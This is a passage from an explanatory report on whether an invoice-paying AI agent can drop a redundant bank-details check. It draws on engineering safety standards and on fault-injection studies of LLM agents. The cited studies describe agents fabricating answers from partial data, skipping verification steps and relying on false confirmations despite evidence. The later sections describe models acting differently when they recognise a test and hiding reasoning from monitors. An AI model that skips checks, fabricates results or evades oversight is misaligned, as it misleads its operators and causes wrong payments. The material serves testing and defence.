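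SQLite's developers say they write an assertion only when they have a proof that it is true. Yet most of what the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop found in SQLite was assertions that turned out to be false in obscure circumstances, which is a reason to be wary of dropping a check because of a proof. V8's engineers, who had also relied on proofs, decided in 2019 to keep their bounds checks. However, SQLite would run three times slower with its assertions on, whereas V8's engineers were not sure anyone would notice the slowdown from keeping their checks.

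### Marking up the invoice procedure

A company could mark the conditions in its invoice procedure in the same way:

| Condition | Marking | In testing | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a number in memory, compared a millisecond ago, still agree | assert() | Stop the test if they differ | Skip the comparison |
| The supplier database really answered during the first check | ALWAYS() | Stop the test if it did not | Hold the payment and call a person |
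| The payment order matches the supplier record just before payment | testcase() | Try a match and a mismatch | Run the second check |

SQLite's developers use the testcase() macro to mark a condition that is sometimes true and sometimes false, and they commit to testing both outcomes. It suits the second check on bank details better than ALWAYS() does. All 1,000 test invoices passed that check, but suppliers do change banks, so the company has no reason to think that a mismatch is impossible. It should write a test invoice with mismatched bank details.

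A compiler applies these markings automatically, but an agent that reads them in its instructions may ignore them. The company would do better to put the checks in the software that releases the money. It would also need its own version of SQLite's test for the release form, such as looking for the second database query in the logs of real payments.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

SQLite's developers also meet a stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Tests must make each decision come out both ways and each condition within it come out both ways. They must also show that each condition can change the decision independently, while the other conditions stay the same. In the invoice procedure, the decision is whether to pay, and the conditions are the results of the two checks:

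| Case | First check | Second check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pay |
| B | Pass | Fail | Hold |
| C | Fail | Pass | Hold |
| D | Fail | Fail | Hold |

Cases A and C differ only in the first check and lead to different decisions, so they show that check's independent effect. Cases A and B do the same for the second check, so case D is unnecessary. For the ten-check procedure mentioned earlier, 11 cases would be enough.

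The 1,000 valid invoices all pass both checks (case A), so they don't show the effect of either one. Running both checks on 20 additional invoices, all with wrong account numbers, supplies only case D, in which an invoice fails both. Comparing A with D can't separate the effects of the two checks, because both results change at once. The testers need case B, in which an invoice passes the first check but fails the second, such as when the supplier changes banks after the first check.

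A never-firing check therefore fails MC/DC, but the failure is a fact about the tests. It may mean that the testers left out a case or that no such case can occur. Developers of aircraft software have to find out which. They generally follow *DO-178C* (2011), guidance from the standards body RTCA that aviation authorities accept for certification. It calls for MC/DC in software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. Developers derive their tests from the written requirements, measure which code the tests miss, and then account for every gap:

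- If the tests are incomplete, the developers add the missing case.
- If the code does something useful that the requirements leave out, they correct the requirements.
- If it is dead code, they remove it. Dead code is there because of a development error, cannot run in any operational configuration and does not trace to a requirement.
- If it is deactivated code, they may keep it. Deactivated code traces to a requirement, but the developers intend it to run only in certain configurations or not at all. They must test it in the configurations that use it, or show that it cannot run by accident.

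*DO-178C* also states that defensive programming is not dead code, although people often confuse the two. The second invoice check runs on every invoice and traces to the written procedure, so it is neither dead nor deactivated. Only its response to a mismatch goes unused in testing. Under these rules, the developers would have to add case B to their tests. Before deleting the check, they would have to change the procedure and explain why the company no longer needs the check.

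### Regulatory Guide 1.174

Operators of American nuclear plants can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change the terms of their licences, including requirements they consider unnecessary. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes a method that the agency's staff accept, though operators may justify a change in other ways. An operator begins by considering why each affected requirement exists. It then has to meet five principles:

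- The change complies with current regulations, unless the operator is requesting an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and fits the NRC's safety goals.
- The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

The main measure of risk is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the fuel:

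| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early are ten times stricter. The NRC treats all these numbers as approximate, and its reviewers examine a proposal more closely the nearer it comes to a limit.

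Nobody could confirm an increase this small by watching a plant. Putting an upper bound of one in a million on the yearly frequency of core damage would take about three million reactor-years without any, by the rule of three. Operators use probabilistic risk assessment instead. They list the events that could start an accident and the combinations of failures that could follow, then estimate how often each combination would occur. The assessment leaves out anything nobody has thought of or knows how to model, such as the influence of how well an organisation is run. The NRC accepts that the size of these omissions is hard or impossible to determine.

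An operator therefore cannot justify a change by its calculated risk alone, but must also show separately that enough defence in depth remains. Among other things, it considers whether the change would make backups less independent or less varied, expose several of them to a common-cause failure, or rely too much on staff procedures in place of equipment. The risk assessment can help show that the layers of defence are still reasonably balanced, but it cannot be the only basis for that conclusion. The operator may still change how it achieves defence in depth, for instance by adding one protection to make up for weakening another.

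In the guide, the NRC considers a policy that might let operators drop any protection beyond the legally required level if it did little to reduce risk or its benefits did not justify its cost. The NRC chose a stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety issues were still emerging, even in a mature industry.

An operator that proposes several changes together must assess each one separately and then all of them combined. Under the same rule, the invoice developer who tests removing each overlapping check separately would also have to test removing both together before doing so.

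In July 2026, the NRC proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing that would make more use of risk assessment (NRC, 2026). Power Magazine reports that the package would also update the controls on changes to a plant's licensing basis. Adequate defence in depth and sufficient safety margins would still be required, according to a letter the NRC published about proposed rules for advanced reactors.

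### Structuralists and rationalists

Nuclear engineers have disagreed about how much weight to give defence in depth relative to risk calculations. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that people had used "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" to resist changes that risk analysis supported. Its examples included delays to requirements for digital control systems. An attached paper by J. N. Sorensen and three committee members describes two schools of thought.

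Structuralists derive safeguards by repeatedly asking what would happen if a barrier failed. They require some protections, such as a containment building and an emergency plan, no matter how unlikely the need for them seems. The best argument for this view is that it doesn't depend on a complete analysis. The fire risk assessments of the time, for example, left out the effects of smoke. A structuralist would have required barriers against smoke anyway, while someone relying on those assessments would have seen no reason for them.

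Rationalists set limits on risk, calculate whether the plant meets them, and then add safeguards to make up for uncertainty in the calculation. This gives them a reason to stop adding safeguards, whereas a structuralist can always ask what happens if the latest one fails too. Quantitative analysis has also found dangers that the structuralist approach missed. Sorensen and colleagues mention a type of coolant leak that crosses between connected systems, which nobody had identified as a significant accident sequence before probabilistic assessment. But a thorough rationalist might conclude that a plant could meet its limits without containment, and the plant's safety would then depend heavily on the calculation being right.

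Sorensen and colleagues proposed an interim compromise that applied structuralist rules to the main lines of defence and rationalist rules to the details. They expected the rationalist view to provide the better foundation once risk models covered most of what mattered. They also conceded that neither school could reliably decide how much defence in depth is enough.

Both schools would keep the second check on the invoices for now. Structuralists would keep it because the first check may fail, and rationalists because the 1,000 clean invoices don't show that problems are rare enough for the check to cost more than it saves. They would disagree only if the company collected much better evidence that such problems almost never occur.

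### When more safeguards make things worse

An extra safeguard may do harm, although both schools assume it does not. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. Each new guard is another person who might secretly help attackers, and one insider may be able to defeat the whole force. Guards may pay less attention if they expect others to be watching, and people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

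Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much the argument about attention depends on its assumptions. In Sagan's model, one guard working alone is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's individual effectiveness. Bunn tried reducing it by 15 per cent or 5 per cent of its current value instead. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the force as a whole is this effective:

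| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the collapse to zero implausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards. He also pointed out that guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight. No public data showed which pattern was closest to reality, so he suggested collecting some from exercises with mock attackers. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a generic security system in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can't show how real guards behave.

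Sagan warned about adding more guards but did not recommend against it. Even with his numbers, a second guard helps, and the decline starts with the third. His argument therefore gives little reason to drop the second invoice check, though it is a fair objection to adding a fourth or fifth. Conventional software runs the same way whether or not another program will check the same invoice, but clerks might be less careful, and so might an agent whose instructions mention a later check. The company can measure this by comparing how many errors the first check misses with and without the second in place.

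### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter how they behave. The Act has no general rule requiring backups, so providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, or in other ways.

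These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls into neither group.

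### Which rules would let the company drop the second check

| Rule | Could the company drop the check? | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite's practice | Only if a mismatch cannot happen | A proof that the record and the payment order cannot change, and that the first check always gets a real answer |
| *DO-178C* | Only after changing the written procedure | An assessment showing that the procedure is safe without it |
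| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Yes | A small estimated increase in losses, enough remaining defence in depth, and monitoring afterwards |
| Structuralist view | Only if other safeguards cover a failure of the first check | An account of what would stop the payment in that case |
| Rationalist view | Yes | Estimated losses within a limit, after allowing for uncertainty |
| Article 15 | Yes, if it applies at all | Evidence that the agent still withstands errors and attacks |

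The clean test of 1,000 invoices meets none of these standards. A clean test of 230,000 would meet the numerical part of the nuclear rule if the company set its limit at the break-even point, but it would provide little evidence about fraud and would not settle the question of defence in depth.

The company's best argument rests on the bank's comparison of name and account number, if the company has not opted out of it. The bank doesn't use the company's supplier record, so it might catch an altered record that both of the company's own checks would pass. To rely on the comparison, the company would have to hold any payment that comes back as a mismatch. It should also test the comparison on a closed account, an edited payment order and a misread digit, which are the cases the second check was meant to catch.

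## Tests that show whether a skipped check mattered

To find out whether a skipped check mattered, testers need cases in which the check was needed. Few ordinary invoices are such cases, so testers create them by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing an error into a running system and seeing whether anything catches it. The invoice company would do this on a copy of its payment system that can't send money.

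### Cases that only the second check can catch

The testers first write down what the second check on bank details is for, because its purpose determines which errors to introduce. They also write down the right outcome for each case, which here is to hold the payment and call a person.

| What the check protects against | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| A supplier changes banks | Let the invoice pass the first check, then enter a new account number in the supplier record |
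| A fraudster edits the payment order | Let the invoice pass the first check, then change the account number in the order |
| A misread digit gets past a failed lookup | Change a digit in the scanned invoice, and make the database return an empty reply during the first check only |

In the last case, a careful agent will notice the empty reply and rightly hold the invoice at once, so the invoice never reaches the second check. The testers should also run a version in which the first lookup falsely returns "match". This disables the first check, much as an interchange intervention on C1 does, but only requires editing a line of text.

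Before involving the agent, the testers can run each case through two short ordinary programs, one that follows the documented procedure and one that leaves out the second check. The first should hold the payment and the second should make it. If both do the same thing, the case can't show whether the second check matters. For example, if the testers change the account number in both the order and the supplier record, both programs will pay. That exposes a weakness in the procedure, but an agent's paying in this case doesn't show that it skipped the check.

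### Boundary, adversarial and clean cases

Boundary cases lie close to the line between paying and holding. The agent should hold payment if the account number in the order differs from the record only in its last digit, or if the record changes a minute before payment. Testers should also include cases that the agent should pay, such as when the two numbers are the same except that one contains spaces.

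Adversarial cases give the agent a reason to skip the check. An invoice might include a note saying the finance department has already confirmed the bank details, or a field reading "bank details match: yes". The testers also edit the payment order, so an agent that trusts the note sends the money to the wrong account.

Each faulty case also needs a matching clean case, with the same supplier, amount and waiting time but no fault. Without clean cases, an agent that held every payment would get a perfect score. Clean cases also show how many errors the agent makes without the fault. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran seven models on the same tasks with and without one wrong argument in the first tool call, such as a different city or patient number. Over 1,085 pairs, the error rate was 74.5 per cent with the wrong argument and 52.4 per cent without it.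 The wrong argument therefore added about 22 percentage points, but someone who saw only the faulty runs might have blamed it for the full 74.5 per cent.

The size of the effect also depended on how the runs were marked. Gurram's figures come from a program that compared each run with the correct tool calls and values. When three language models marked the same pairs by majority vote, the increase was only 2.5 points. Their reference texts described the task but did not contain the answer, so the models had no way to check whether a reported temperature was correct. The invoice testers can avoid this problem because they know which account should receive the money.

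### What three different agents would do

Suppose three agents all carry out the first check. One also carries out the second check properly, another skips it, and a third queries the database but ignores the reply.

| Test | Keeps the check | Drops the check | Ignores the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean invoice | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Wrong account number on arrival | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Payment order edited after the first check | Holds | Pays | Pays |
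| Second database query in the log | Present | Absent | Present |
| Clean invoice, second reply changed to "no match" | Holds | Pays | Pays |

The agent that drops the check and the agent that runs it but ignores the reply produce the same outcome, so testers need the log to tell them apart. Testers also have to record the outcome, because the log doesn't show whether an agent that ran the check acted on the reply. Both checks may use the same database tool, so the log must also include the time, account number and reply for each query.

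The distinction affects the fix. If the agent drops the query, the company can have its payment software make the query automatically. That won't help with an agent that ignores the reply, so the software would also have to block the payment after a mismatch.

### Removing the check on purpose

A set of tests may be unable to detect a missing check. Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. Testers make small deliberate changes to a program, run the tests on each altered version, and count how many of the changes cause a test to fail. Coverage measures show only which code the tests ran, not whether the tests would fail if that code were wrong.

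Three altered versions of the invoice agent would be enough to start with: one without the second check, one that ignores that check's reply, and one with neither check. Testing with the 1,000 clean invoices would detect none of them. Testing with twenty invoices that arrive with wrong account numbers would detect only the version with neither check. Testing with a single edited payment order would detect all three, if the agent behaves consistently.

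*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applies the method to ten systems in which several agents share a job. In one of them, an agent that answers customers' questions must not change seat bookings. Removing that restriction leaves most ordinary requests unaffected, so it resembles a check that never fires. The researchers made 1,084 altered versions and tested them with three kinds of ordinary test suite: a developer's quick tests, a random selection, and tests of whole tasks. The best suite detected 72 per cent of the changes when any difference in how the agents worked together counted as detection, and 56 per cent when only calls to forbidden tools counted.

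The ordinary suites were worst at detecting removed restrictions, catching 19 to 28 per cent of them. A reference suite that tested every restriction caught all the removals, as it was designed to. But in the researchers' software, removing a restriction did not make the forbidden tool usable. That required a different change, which moved the tool to the agent's list of permitted tools. The low detection rates therefore show that ordinary tests rarely check restrictions, not that three-quarters of the removals would have allowed a forbidden booking.

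Deleting an instruction may not delete the behaviour. *AgentAssay* (2026) includes a change that removes a randomly selected instruction from an agent's prompt. An invoice agent might still make the second query without the instruction, because it has learned from other material that payments need checking. If the tests then show no difference, the testers may wrongly conclude that the tests can't detect a missing check. It is safer to remove the check in the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, and to confirm from the log that the query was not made.

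### How many cases to run

Because a language model's behaviour varies between runs, one success per case is not enough. If the model misses no faults in 60 independent cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is about 5 per cent, by the rule of three. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 300 cases without a miss. The company would need 360 runs to test 60 cases of each of the plan's three hazards, plus a clean twin for every case.

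Rare skipping takes more runs to detect. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 left out the payment confirmation in only four or five of 1,250 runs. At that rate, a tester would need more than 800 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The 60 cases should also use different invoices rather than repeat the same one.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and used the majority result. This is reasonable for deciding whether a test suite detects a deliberate change, but it would be a mistake for measuring an agent, because an agent that skipped the check in one run out of three would appear never to skip it.

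These numbers are small compared with the 30,000 ordinary invoices calculated earlier, because every faulty case now needs the check. But the tests no longer show how often such cases occur, so the company has to estimate that separately and multiply it by the share the agent misses. If problems reach the second check once in 10,000 invoices and the agent misses 5 per cent of them, one invoice in 200,000 is paid wrongly. A company that pays 100,000 invoices a year would make a wrong payment about once every two years.

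### What agents do with incomplete data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults on a larger scale. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, gives an agent real files, databases and a small web server, and contains 30 tasks with known answers. The researchers used nine types of fault, including timeouts, refused permissions and replies with part of the data missing. Every task could still be solved by another route. They tested four agents in 2,100 faulted runs:

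| Agent | Fabricated answer | Honest failure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

A fabricated answer here is a wrong or unsupported value that the agent presents as fact. In one example, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. An honest failure, such as saying the data are unavailable, is much less dangerous because somebody can follow it up.

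Fabrication depended more on the type of fault than on the model. Agents fabricated an answer in 38 per cent of runs with truncated but plausible data. When the system refused permission to read a file, they fabricated an answer in 15 per cent of runs and failed honestly in 78 per cent. The researchers then kept the point of failure the same and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated an answer in 35 per cent of runs with misleading partial data and 16 per cent with an explicit refusal.

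Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for the mechanism in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and builds on them. In 91 per cent of the runs in which a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. The remaining runs were too few to show whether repeating it more often would have helped, and in this environment the same call would have returned the same bad data. The second check on bank details is more promising, because the reply may be different a month later.

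Reasoning before acting also protected against bad data. When the researchers removed the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before each action, the share of correct answers barely changed, from 45.6 to 45.5 per cent. But fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, because agents that would have failed without making anything up now invented an answer. A developer who removed the reasoning to save money and counted only correct answers would have seen almost no loss, even on a test full of faults.

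Telling the agents never to invent data reduced fabrication to 13.7 per cent overall, but not on truncated data, where the rate went from 38 to 40 per cent. If an agent doesn't detect that half the table is missing, it doesn't recognise that it is inventing data.

### A monitor that compares answers with tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch these errors. Once an error message has appeared, a stronger language model reviews each of the agent's steps and can tell it to change course. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor goes through a series of checks, most of them in ordinary code:

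1. It looks for the answer's main values in the tools' outputs and objects if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value it can look for, it asks the agent to restate the result.
3. It recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any objection under the first step, since a correct total may not appear in any output.
4. If the answer passes, a language model checks only whether it addresses the original question.

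When the monitor flags an answer, it sends the answer back for one revision but does not block it. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and fabricated ones fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. Claude Haiku also fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

In an early version, a language model judged whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. The model had no way to check which answers were right, so its objections were little better than guesses. Comparing a number with a database reply is easier, and code can do it reliably.

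But the monitor did little about truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38 to 32 per cent. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Truncation produced no error message to trigger the review, and a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. The monitor would have the same weakness with invoices. If a fraudster edits the payment order, the false account number appears in a tool's output, so the monitor's first step would accept it. The company would still need to compare the order with the supplier record.

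A monitor can also look useful just because it stops a lot of answers. Gurram tested one that made an agent abstain after a second tool error, or when its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, wrong answers fell from 55.8 to 32.8 per cent of tasks, but the monitor had stopped a third of all answers. Stopping the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to 37.1 per cent. When Gurram marked the runs again with the stricter program, the agent had got 100 of the 186 stopped tasks wrong without the monitor, fewer than the 130 expected from random stopping. Kaynar and colleagues have better evidence for their monitor because it raised the number of correct answers, which stopping answers alone can't do.

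### Whether the agent could have known in time

When an agent acts on a planted error, it may have ignored evidence of the error, checked too late, or never checked. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes what a tester needs to know to distinguish these cases. The researchers tested five models on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, in a total of 1,191 runs with planted errors.

In one kind of fault, the agent tries to change a flight booking, and the tool returns "success" but leaves the booking unchanged. The agent can discover this by reading the booking again. If it tells the customer that the flight has changed before rereading the booking, it had no contrary evidence when it made the false statement. He and colleagues therefore record when the contrary evidence appears and when the agent first uses the affected fact. The evidence must come first for a tester to claim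 that the agent saw it and still relied on the error.

The agent must also be able to obtain the evidence. For every case, the researchers kept an example of a permitted series of steps that would have revealed the error before the agent used it. The evidence had to come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concern the same booking and request, and be enough to refute the error. The fault must not have altered the evidence to agree with the false reply. In the invoice test, the supplier record would qualify if the agent is allowed to read it and the testers have changed only the payment order.

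The researchers analysed 141 runs with a falsely confirmed booking change. The agent relied on the confirmation in 101 of them:

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs that relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|
| Before first use | 17 |
| After first use | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Contrary evidence appeared in 44 of these runs, but it came in time in only 17. A report that gave only the total of 101 would not distinguish agents that ignored the evidence from agents that never looked for it. For the invoice company, the 57 runs correspond to an agent that drops the check, the 17 to one that ignores the reply, and the 27 to one that checks the bank details after paying. In 26 of those 27 runs, the agent had stopped repeating the false statement by the end, but for the invoice company, a correction after payment would not bring the money back.

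Models differed greatly in how often they checked the booking. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking before using the confirmation in all 29 runs and relied on the false confirmation in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged booking in 30 runs and relied on the confirmation every time. When the instructions no longer included a cue to reread the booking, the agent reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false confirmation in all 115, up from 76.

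Agents don't always use the evidence they see. In another kind of fault, the researchers moved a return flight to an impossibly early date but left the outbound date in the same reply. The agents had the evidence from the start, yet they used the false date in all 149 runs. A test that checks only whether the agent made a query would pass all of those runs.

### Faults that never take effect

A planted fault may have no effect, and the run then looks like a success. In RetryRealistic, a fault fires only if the agent makes a particular tool call, and in 118 of the 2,100 runs the agent never made it. The truncation fault fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, sometimes because the reply contained only one row.

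Kaynar and colleagues still count these runs in their results. They designed 324 runs to give the agent truncated data, but only 223 did. The 38 per cent fabrication rate therefore probably understates how often agents fabricate when data really are missing. The rate could be as high as 56 per cent if all the fabrications occurred in those 223 runs. If the invoice testers lost cases at the same rate, they would have to run about 87 to get 60 usable ones.

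An agent that makes no tool calls can look very robust. In Gurram's experiment, Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, usually because it wrote its final answer along with its first request. Its error rate was already 95 per cent without the fault, and it hardly changed when the researcher planted a wrong argument. Among runs in which the altered call worked without error messages, the fault raised the error rate by 45 points, twice the increase across all runs.

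The same problem arises when a tester plants a mismatch only in the second database reply. An agent that skips the check never receives that reply and pays as usual. A careless analyst might then exclude the run because the fault was never triggered, and so discard the evidence that the agent skipped the check. Planting an error in the payment order is a better way to detect a skipped check, because the error is there whether or not the agent looks for it.

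### Testing the agent and testing its auditor

Testers can plant a fault while the agent is working or in the record of a finished run. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that plants faults while the agent is working. The tool records a run with all its tool replies, then runs the agent again with one reply changed. It replays the recorded replies to matching calls, so the two runs have the same history up to the fault. Developers can then add a fix and run the agent a third time against the same fault.

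The researchers wrote or adapted 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault, and the five agents they tested passed between 77 and 105. All five did worst with bad data that came without an error message, passing between 13 and 29 of the 40 such scenarios. When asked for India's current population, three agents gave the 2011 census figure that the researchers had planted, although the reply included the year. But all five ignored simple hidden instructions in all ten scenarios that included them, so the invoice testers may need subtler attacks.

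Fixes helped only with particular faults. Repeating failed calls raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10, but its score on outdated data was 4 without the fix and 3 with it. When the researchers combined all their fixes, the score on timeouts was only 6, so a company that adds several safeguards should also test them together. Mazumder and Lia caution that a confirmed fix shows only that one fault in one scenario no longer causes the failure.

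Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, planted faults in finished records to test verifiers, the programs that read an agent's record and decide whether the agent did its job. They made 637 pairs of records, one faulty and one clean in each. In some faulty records, they deleted a tool call and its result. In others, they deleted only the action and left its result, so the outcome looked right but no action in the record had produced it.

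Their own verifier, Sauron, checks each claim against the log or the final state of the system before relying on it. It detected 97 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 per cent of the clean records. A verifier that saw only the agent's final response detected 51 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 68 per cent of the clean records. When that verifier was given the full log, it detected 84 per cent and its false alarms fell to 13 per cent.

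The invoice company can use these results to estimate how well an automated auditor might notice a missing query, but not how often its own agent leaves one out. For that, it needs a live test such as AgentCheck. When Sanayei and colleagues deleted a call, they made sure that the record contained no other successful call with the same tool and arguments. But the company's two bank-details checks may send the same query, so an auditor that did well on these pairs could still mistake the first check for the second. The company should test its auditor on records from which it has deleted only the later query.

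### Whether planted faults are realistic

Planted faults may be easier or stranger than real ones. In the study by Phan and colleagues, a model corrected planted arithmetic errors more easily than its own mistakes, and something similar may be true of tools. Sauron also did worse on real errors. In 117 recorded runs with errors that people had marked, it located 73 per cent of the errors, and both located and correctly classified 44 per cent. That task is harder than judging one stated requirement, so the comparison with 97 per cent is not exact, but the lower scores are a reason not to expect 97 per cent in practice.

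Testers can answer part of this objection by producing faults through their natural causes. Kaynar and colleagues used the operating system to remove an agent's permission to read a file, instead of sending it an invented error message. This also let them test whether agents could repair the fault, which would have been impossible with an invented message. When they allowed agents to change the permissions back, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent.

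There is limited evidence that simulated tools give similar results to real ones. In a small pilot, Gurram ran four models on the same 80 tasks with both kinds of tool. The models made up results without a successful tool call in 13.8 per cent of the simulated runs and 11.6 per cent of the real ones. But GPT-4.1's rate differed by almost 9 points between the two, and the pilot did not include planted faults.

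Test cases for the invoice agent need less realism to show whether the second check can stop a wrong payment than to estimate how many wrong payments the company will avoid. An edited account number is the same text whether a tester or a fraudster typed it. But a tester may choose different invoices, timing and amounts than a fraudster would, so the company should base some of its cases on past frauds and mistakes.

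### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may carry out every check there and skip some in ordinary work. Sanayei and colleagues include a simulated version among their pairs, in which they insert a statement that the agent cut its work short because it seemed to be under evaluation. This tests whether a verifier detects such a statement, but not how often models behave differently under test or whether they would write it down. The researchers cite work showing that models trained against monitors of their reasoning can learn to hide the evidence.

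The agent can't single out the faulty invoice cases and check only those, because a case with an edited payment order looks the same as its clean twin until the agent makes the second query and compares the order with the invoice. It could still recognise that it is being tested, for instance from invented supplier names or a database that always responds instantly. The testers should copy real invoices and use the ordinary payment software with only the final transfer disabled.

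Testers can also compare test logs with logs from live work. If the agent makes the second query on every test invoice but on only nine in ten live ones, the test results don't describe its normal behaviour. This comparison needs no planted faults, which could alert the agent that it is being tested. It would reveal skipped queries, but it would miss an agent that always makes the query and ignores the reply only when nobody seems to be testing it.

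### Faults nobody has tried

No test plan includes every fault. Supporters of mutation testing reply with the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests sensitive enough to detect simple errors will also detect most complex ones. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) relies on this hypothesis when it changes only one line in each altered program. The hypothesis concerns errors in programs, and it is less clear whether it holds for an agent whose behaviour depends on the wording of a reply. AgentCheck plants one fault at a time, so its results don't show what happens when two tools fail together.

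The invoice company can reply that it doesn't need to think of every way a payment order can go wrong, because the second check only compares the order with the supplier record. A change of bank, fraud and a misread digit all make the two differ. If the agent reliably holds payments when the order and the record differ, it should also do so when the cause is one nobody has imagined.

That argument doesn't apply to faults that leave the order and the record in agreement, or that prevent the comparison. The testers can plant some of these faults too. If they alter the supplier record before the invoice arrives, they can see whether any safeguard outside the procedure catches the error that both checks miss. If they take the database offline during both checks, the agent should hold the payment, because neither check has happened.
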